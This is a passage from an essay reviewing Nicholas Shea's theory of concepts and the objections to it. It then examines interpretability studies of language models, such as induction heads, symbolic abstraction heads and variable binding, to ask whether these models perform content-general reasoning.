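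Studies of brain damage provide some support for separating labels from the information they give access to. People with semantic dementia lose their knowledge of most kinds of things and may be unable to say what a cup is for. People with semantic aphasia have trouble selecting and combining such knowledge, but they still have much of it and can use it in simple tasks or when given helpful cues. So people can lose control over their knowledge without losing the knowledge itself, although this does not show that the control uses labels.

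Labels must meet two demands that are hard to reconcile. Formal reasoning requires the label DOG to work the same way in "dog bites man" and "man bites dog". Yet the two thoughts call up very different scenes, so a label's role in a thought must affect what it retrieves. Shea tentatively suggests that DOG picks out a region in a space of possible perceptions, and that making the dog the biter narrows this region to dogs that are doing something. He offers no working model of this process.

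Shea's theory builds on earlier attempts to combine the two styles. LISA, a computer model by Hummel and Holyoak, connects a perception-like network, which handles classification and simulation, to symbol-like units, which the system uses for logical inference. Chris Eliasmith's semantic pointers are compressed versions of perceptual representations. A system can combine them into sentence-like structures, or unpack one to recover roughly what it was made from. In 2021 Shea presented both as possible models of concepts, but in the book he prefers labels, which need not resemble what they stand for.

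In the Brains Blog's 2025 *Symposium* on the book, Heemskerk and Piccinini defended a view closer to Eliasmith's. They argued, in *Predication as Structural Representation; Concepts as Information Compression-Decompression Hubs*, that sentence-like thoughts and simulations are two ends of one scale and differ in how tightly they restrict possible combinations. On their view, concepts compress simulations into thoughts and expand thoughts into simulations. Shea could accept much of this, since he already treats the two kinds of step as differing by degree, and Heemskerk and Piccinini still use concepts as the link.

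Margolis, in *Some Roles for Language in Concept-Driven Thinking*, noted that Shea says little about inner speech, although people often talk themselves through problems. Words might make it possible, or at least easier, to combine concepts freely. It is easy to say "colourless green ideas", for example, but someone thinking without words might never combine those concepts. If Margolis is right, people owe some of their capacity for content-general thought to language. Anyone who holds the stronger view, that free combination requires language, has to explain why some people with severe language impairments can still solve logic problems. Language models, by contrast, handle words well but, as Shea noted in *Symposium on Concepts at the Interface*, lack many of the systems people use to run simulations.

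### Finding what is relevant

Someone who can reason from any belief needs a way to find the relevant ones. Philosophers call this the frame problem, a name first used for a narrower puzzle in AI about updating beliefs after a change. Any belief could turn out to be relevant. For example, deforestation in Borneo may matter to a person choosing breakfast, because the margarine may contain palm oil. But checking every belief would take far too long, and no simple rule determines which to skip. Shea raised this problem in 2021 and left it for "another day".

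In the book, Shea observes that basic deep networks largely avoid the frame problem because they have no list of memories to search. Training has already adjusted their weights to reflect which features of an input matter. But they still face the difficulty with long histories that Gallistel and King described, which Shea now calls the if-then problem. Adding explicit memory avoids that difficulty but reintroduces the need to search memories, as in episodic control.

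Shea suggests that human thought does better by using network-like processing to retrieve what is relevant. Suppose a great-aunt arrives at a family gathering, and the only space on the sofa is next to a relative she is likely to insult. When someone imagines the scene, their system for tracking people's movements predicts that she will head for the space, and their system for tracking social relations predicts a disaster. They reach these predictions without going through everything they know about aunts and sofas. Long experience has shaped each system to produce one or two important considerations, which the person can then deliberately weigh together.

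The same model can also produce different considerations on different occasions. Shea cites Grand and colleagues (2022) on spaces that arrange animals by many features at once. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a tiger has size 7 and danger 9, a dolphin has size 7 and danger 2, and a snake has size 1 and danger 9. The tiger's nearest neighbour is the dolphin if the thought is about transport, because size matters, and the snake if it is about safety, because danger matters. The other concepts in the thought determine which dimension counts. Shea compares retrieval in such a space to the path of a comet. The path depends on every body in the solar system, but each one's pull doesn't have to be calculated separately because the gravitational field around the comet already combines them.

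People still need content-general reasoning for situations unlike anything they have experienced. Einstein could ask what someone chasing a beam of light would see, and work out an answer that no trained response could have given him. Shea calls his solution partial and points out that people overlook relevant facts. They also teach each other ways to prompt their memory, such as asking who, what, where, when and why. His proposal plausibly explains how people find familiar kinds of relevant information, but he assembles it from separate findings and does not test a complete system.

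### Machery's objections

Edouard Machery, a philosopher at the University of Pittsburgh, reviewed the book in May 2026. He called it a major contribution but doubted that Shea had explained what ties a label to its models. CAT can call up an image of a cat on one occasion and a belief about cats on another, but it can also make someone think of poetry. If CAT labels knowledge of poetry too, it labels nearly everything and no longer picks out anything in particular. Limiting the label to models about cats would not solve the problem, because Machery wants to know what makes, say, a program for moving one's hand "about" cats.

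Shea's distinction between faithful steps and mere associations suggests a partial answer. An image of a cat can be accurate or inaccurate about that cat, whereas a poem that happens to come to mind usually can't be either. But this assumes the image already has a content, and Shea deliberately leaves open in the book how mental representations get their contents.

Machery also questions Shea's account of what makes two uses of a concept uses of the same concept. Shea holds that the labels can differ from one occasion to the next, and that they belong to the same concept because they connect to the same lasting store of information. But formal reasoning depends on the form of thoughts, so Machery argues that its concepts must be identified by their own form and not by their connections to something else. He says Shea could reply that a label keeps the same form within an episode of reasoning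 but not across episodes. Machery then asks why labels that can keep their form within an episode can't also keep it across episodes.

Algebra shows that the reply is at least coherent. The letter x can stand for different numbers in different problems, as long as it doesn't change partway through one. Arguments that continue after a break are harder to explain. If someone learns on Monday that Abe is a sparrow and on Friday that all sparrows fly, they have to match Friday's label for sparrows with what they stored on Monday before they can conclude that Abe flies. On Shea's account, the connection to the store does this matching, so even a simple formal inference can depend on a process that isn't formal.

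The objection to Shea's treatment of the frame problem is harder to answer. Machery points out that similarity is not the same as relevance. Rearranging a space so that size counts and danger doesn't will help only if size is what matters, and working that out may itself be the frame problem. In the example of the animals, the word "transport" indicates what matters. But a shipper who has never lost an animal to heat may have no trained response that brings temperature to mind. Machery also sees a tension in the idea of a label. A concept would have to connect to very many models to explain how relevant facts can come from anywhere, but then it would hardly work as a label. Shea can reply with his modest claim that people look for relevant facts in several imperfect ways and often miss some. But this doesn't explain how they sometimes succeed without an obvious cue, as when a scientist realises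 that a finding from a distant field bears on a theory.

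## Language models, 2022 to 2026: does the claim still hold?

In 2021 Shea treated GPT-3 as a set of trained dispositions for handling very long inputs. Suppose a user types three English words with their French translations, then a fourth English word. A conventional program would store the three pairs and work through them one at a time. On Shea's account, GPT-3 takes the whole text as a single input and responds as its training has disposed it to. He thought this method still faced the problem of too many possible histories.

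Researchers have since traced some of the steps between the input and the output, and several of them look content-general.

### Heads that continue a pattern

A transformer breaks text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and keeps a list of numbers for each one. Every layer adds to these numbers, and components called attention heads move information between the lists. For the current token, a head computes a query, compares it with a key for each earlier token, and copies information mainly from the tokens whose keys match best.

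In 2022 Olsson and colleagues described induction heads, which continue repeated patterns. *Copy-Paste Language Models* (2026) explains that if A was followed by B earlier in the text and A appears again, an induction head attends to the earlier B and makes B more likely as the next token. According to the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), small models do this with two kinds of head. A head in an earlier layer adds information about the previous token to each token's list, so B's list records that B came after A. When A appears again, the induction head uses this information to attend to B.

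The standard test of copying uses a string of random tokens, repeated once. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows 2.5 billion ordered pairs, so a network can't have learned a separate disposition for each. In small models, removing the induction heads makes them worse at learning from examples in the text. The mechanism is more complicated in larger models. *Copy-Paste Language Models* found that ordinary models with 1.7 billion parameters copied random strings less accurately as the distance between the two copies grew, while models with a purpose-built copying component were almost perfect at every length.

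There are reasons for and against calling an induction head content-general. It handles any text but only text, much as the modular addition network handles any pair of numbers but only numbers. It is also useful only because text often repeats itself. But people can write about anything, so a procedure that works for all text covers far more subjects than modular addition does.

Millière argues that content-specificity is a matter of degree, because he thinks induction heads give transformers a "fuzzy" kind of variable binding. A digital computer keeps each value in its own slot, whereas a transformer stores values in parts of its vectors that don't always work like separate slots. What fills a role can therefore affect how the network represents the role. Shea also accepts degrees, but his reason was that some patterns of inference work for more subjects than others. A network could follow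 a completely general rule and still be fuzzy in Millière's sense.

### A rule for arbitrary tokens

An induction head only repeats sequences from earlier in its input. In *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Yang, Campbell and colleagues (2025) studied a task that this kind of copying can't solve. A model is given random tokens in the pattern "iac ilege iac", then "ptest yi ptest", then "ks ixe", and has to continue with "ks". The rule here is ABA, whereas under the other rule, ABB, the answer would be "ixe". Llama-3.1 70B, a language model from Meta, got 95% of these puzzles right after two examples.

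Yang and colleagues proposed that three kinds of attention head do the work:

- Symbol abstraction heads, in early layers, label each token A or B by its relation to the other tokens in the same example.
- Symbolic induction heads, in middle layers, predict which label comes next.
- Retrieval heads, in later layers, find the token that has this label in the unfinished example and output it.

To test this, they built pairs of prompts like these:

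| Rule | First example | Second example | Unfinished example | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ABA | iac ilege iac | ptest yi ptest | ks ixe | ks |
| ABB | ilege iac iac | yi ptest ptest | ixe ks | ks |

Both prompts have the same answer, and their examples end in the same tokens, "iac" and "ptest". Only the labels of those tokens differ. The researchers ran the model on the ABB prompt, recorded a head's output at the last token of each example, and inserted it at the same places while the model processed the ABA prompt. If the head passed on only the token's identity, the model's output should not change, but if it passed on the label, the model should move towards "ixe", which is the answer to neither prompt.

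They scored each head by how much changing it shifted the gap between the model's scores for two answers. In an invented example, the model first gives "ks" a score of 5 and "ixe" a score of 2, and after the change it gives them 3 and 4. "Ixe" has moved from 3 behind to 1 ahead, so the head scores 4. A few heads scored clearly above chance, and they were in the expected layers. Similar tests identified the other two kinds of head.

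The model's performance also depended on these heads. When the researchers disabled heads in order, starting with the highest scores, the probability of the right answer quickly fell to zero. When they started with low-scoring heads in the same layers instead, they had to disable almost all the heads in the model to get the same result.

The same three stages appeared in all the models tested from the Gemma-2, Qwen2.5 and Llama-3.1 families. The four GPT-2 models, however, did badly at the task and showed no robust sign of symbol abstraction heads.

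This is strong evidence that ordinary training can produce content-general steps, because nothing about "iac" or "ptest" makes the answer right. The overall method was general, but some of the parts that carried it out were more specialised. The first two kinds of head kept some information about which tokens they were handling, although a simple classifier could still read the rule from their output with over 98% accuracy on tokens it had not seen. When Yang and colleagues studied analogies between words, such as pairs of opposites, they found the same three stages but often different heads.

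### Does it take a memory?

Yang and colleagues point out that their mechanism needs separate places for separate items. A transformer has these because it keeps a list of numbers for each token in the current text, which they compare to Graves and colleagues' external memory. The comparison suggests that a transformer isn't a basic deep network, because it keeps this record and its heads search it by content. Shea counts what an LSTM holds in its activity as temporary explicit memory, and by that standard a transformer has one too. He didn't describe GPT-3 this way in 2021, but if the description is right, Yang and colleagues' findings fit his view that explicit memory and general procedures work well together.

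Smolensky (2025) showed in *Mechanisms of Symbol Processing for In-Context Learning in Transformer Networks* that a suitably built transformer can in principle carry out any symbolic computation. The result does not establish what a transformer will learn.

Li and Webb (2026), in *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, studied learning directly by training small networks from scratch on the ABA and ABB puzzles, with one complete example in each prompt. They measured the average difference in activity between the two rules at the example's last token, then added this difference to the network's activity on new prompts. The flip rate is how often the network then gave the other rule's answer. A high flip rate means that the network represents the rule in much the same way whatever the tokens are.

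| What they varied | Less diverse training | Flip rate | More diverse training | Flip rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of training examples | 200 | near 0% | 100,000 | 100% |
| Number of different tokens | 50 | 0% | 500 or more | close to 100% |
| Number of rules, with 100 tokens | 2 | 5% | 10 | 95% |
| Share of tokens tied to one role | all | near 0% | none | 98% |

The network's design mattered much less. Li and Webb removed several features of the transformer that seemed useful for handling symbols, and the flip rate stayed at about 90% or higher. They then trained a plain network with four hidden layers and no attention. It took about twice as many training steps as the transformer, but its flip rate was 100% in all five runs.

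That plain network is a basic deep network in Shea's sense, so his first premise can't be true of basic deep networks for every kind of training data. He had allowed for exceptions, and his reason for the premise helps to explain this one. A network learns little about cherries from pictures of trains, but each ABA puzzle it trains on gives it evidence about all the others.

The result doesn't affect his second premise, about long histories. The plain network received all five tokens of a puzzle at once and in fixed positions, so it had nothing to remember. Li and Webb also don't know how it represents the rule. Even their transformers only partly matched the large models, since they developed symbol abstraction heads but applied the rule to new tokens differently.

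### Shortcuts and general procedures together

Wu, Geiger and Millière (2025), in *How Do Transformers Learn Variable Binding in Symbolic Programs?*, studied how a general procedure developed in a transformer during training. They trained the transformer on 17-line programs made of statements such as "k = 2", "j = k" and "w = j". It had to give the value of the variable named in the last line, such as w, which meant following a chain of up to four statements and ignoring statements outside that chain.

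The network learned in three phases. In the first 800 training steps it learned only to answer with a number, and was right about 12% of the time. Accuracy then jumped to 56% because the network had learned two shortcuts, giving the number on the first line or the one on the second. These often worked because the researchers' method of generating programs tended to put the starting points of long chains near the top. Much later, accuracy rose again and eventually passed 99.9% on new programs.

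To find out what had changed, Wu and colleagues replaced the number at the start of a chain and traced the effect through the network. In the fully trained network, the number usually moved from one statement to the next, layer by layer, until it reached the variable in the question. They also found that the network's lists of numbers held values and variable names in separate parts. Swapping only the part for values changed the answer as predicted in 92% of cases, and swapping the part for names did so in 87%.

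The network never lost the first-line shortcut. When the answer was on the first line, it still mostly sent it straight to the end, and it used the general procedure when the shortcut would have failed. The shortcut is close to content-specific, since it is reliable only because of a fact about these particular programs. Without being designed to, the network therefore ended up with something like the division of labour Shea recommends, with a trained response that takes little computation for easy cases and a general procedure for the rest.

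The general procedure also has limits. Wu and colleagues tested chains of at most four statements, and later links in the chain depended on later layers. A conventional program can repeat an instruction any number of times, but a network with 12 layers would presumably run out of layers on a long enough chain.

*Assign and Add* (2026) studies small transformers that have to combine variable binding with modular addition. For example, a task might set a to 5 and b to 9 and ask for their sum on a clock. Looking up the two values is fairly general, while the addition is content-specific on Shea's 2024 definition. So even a small network can learn to use the result of a fairly general computation in a content-specific one.

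### When the conclusion is believable

People are more likely to judge an argument's validity correctly when the right answer agrees with common sense. Psychologists call this a content effect. Validity and common sense conflict in "All mammals can fly; whales are mammals; therefore whales can fly", which is valid but has an absurd conclusion, and in "All flowers need water; roses need water; therefore roses are flowers", which is invalid but has a true one. Lampinen and colleagues reported similar effects in language models in 2024. Millière notes that both people and models tend to do better when the content of a problem is familiar and plausible.

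If a model judged arguments only by content-general steps, an argument's subject wouldn't affect the answer. Content effects are therefore good evidence that something else contributes. They don't show that models lack general procedures, just as they don't show that people lack them.

There are at least two ways to explain them. The general procedure may be sensitive to content, so that information about whales affects a step that should depend only on the form of the argument. Yang and colleagues suggest this possibility because they found traces of particular tokens in the attention heads they studied. Or the procedure may depend only on form but compete with a quick trained response such as "whales can't fly", much as the first-line shortcut coexists with chain-following in Wu and colleagues' network. Shea's account of human thought fits the second explanation more naturally, since he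 thinks the same concepts take part in both content-specific and content-general steps. Accuracy scores can't distinguish the two explanations, and Yang and colleagues leave the question to future work.

### Do language models have concepts?

Shea thinks concepts let people run simulations as well as apply general procedures. Sarah Fisher's *Distinctively Human*, written for the Brains Blog symposium on his book, argues that language models can't run these simulations. Someone deciding whether to plant lavender by the front door can imagine how it would look and the sound of bees on the way out in the morning. ChatGPT gives sensible advice about this, but Fisher thinks it can't simulate seeing, smelling or picking lavender because it has never done so. She adds that language models don't seem to have a long-term store of facts about lavender either, and instead generate a likely continuation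 of the text each time. Shea's theory requires that genuine concepts can be plugged into other systems to run simulations, and Fisher thinks language models fail this test. She leaves open whether they reason abstractly.

Shea replied that "concept" is a theoretical term with several possible definitions. A demanding one would require everything he describes in people, including working memory, control of attention, and a "global playground" where information from different systems comes together in one picture of a situation. A less demanding one might require only the ability to combine representations freely, and could include young children, some computer systems and perhaps some animals. He didn't think the choice mattered much, as long as it was clear which abilities a definition included and what they explained.

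Shea thought the deeper difference was that current chatbots lack the hybrid of general reasoning and specialised simulation, which in his view helps people with the frame problem. He was unsure how long this would last. AI systems can take in pictures and video, and some control robots. Even a model trained only on text may learn which colours resemble each other, and Shea wondered whether that already gives it a specialised system for simulating colours. Combining many such systems might be "just around the computational corner", or far beyond anything now in prospect.

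Yang and colleagues' findings bear on the question Fisher left open, and favour the view that language models do some abstract reasoning. They are much less relevant to the hybrid Shea says is missing, because combining variable binding with addition is very different from imagining a sofa, a great-aunt and a family quarrel in one scene. Adding a camera would not be enough to produce that hybrid, because the model would also have to use what it had learned from images to work out what would happen in a situation it had only read about.

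### Writing the steps down

Many language models now write out long chains of reasoning before they answer, and can use tools such as calculators, files and search engines. Shea's 2021 paper doesn't discuss these abilities, so what follows applies his definitions to new cases.

Written reasoning seems to qualify as explicit memory. If a model writes "the total so far is 20", it can retrieve that sentence later and compute with it without changing its weights. Writing down each intermediate result also gets round the limit on chains of variables, because the model can use the same layers again for the next step, like the adder in Gallistel and King's argument. A file that the model can search and add to is even closer to the growing stores that Shea had in mind. A calculator supplies a procedure that works the same way for any numbers, whatever the model itself does.

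A language model might treat its own notes as just more text to respond to, much as Shea thinks an LSTM treats the information it has stored. We can't tell from the notes whether the model applies a general procedure to them, because it could write a textbook inference as a result of having seen many like it.

High scores don't show which style of computation a language model uses either. By late 2026, language models had solved some of the most famous open problems in mathematics. The solutions can't have been in their training data, but this rules out only the crudest version of the idea that the models just repeat what they have seen. In Li and Webb's experiments, networks with a flip rate near zero were almost as accurate on ordinary test puzzles as networks with a rate of 98%. When every token had a fixed role, a network could learn which tokens went with which answer. The difference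 appeared only when the researchers reversed the roles and the networks with a small vocabulary failed.

Successful generalisation doesn't prove that a network's computation is content-general, because the modular addition network generalised well using a procedure that works only for modular addition. A difficult proof probably needs both kinds of computation. A mathematician may try a lemma because it has helped with similar problems, which is a content-specific step, and then apply it by rules that hold for any subject, which is a content-general one. A computer can check that each line of the finished proof follows from the others, but this doesn't show how the model found them.
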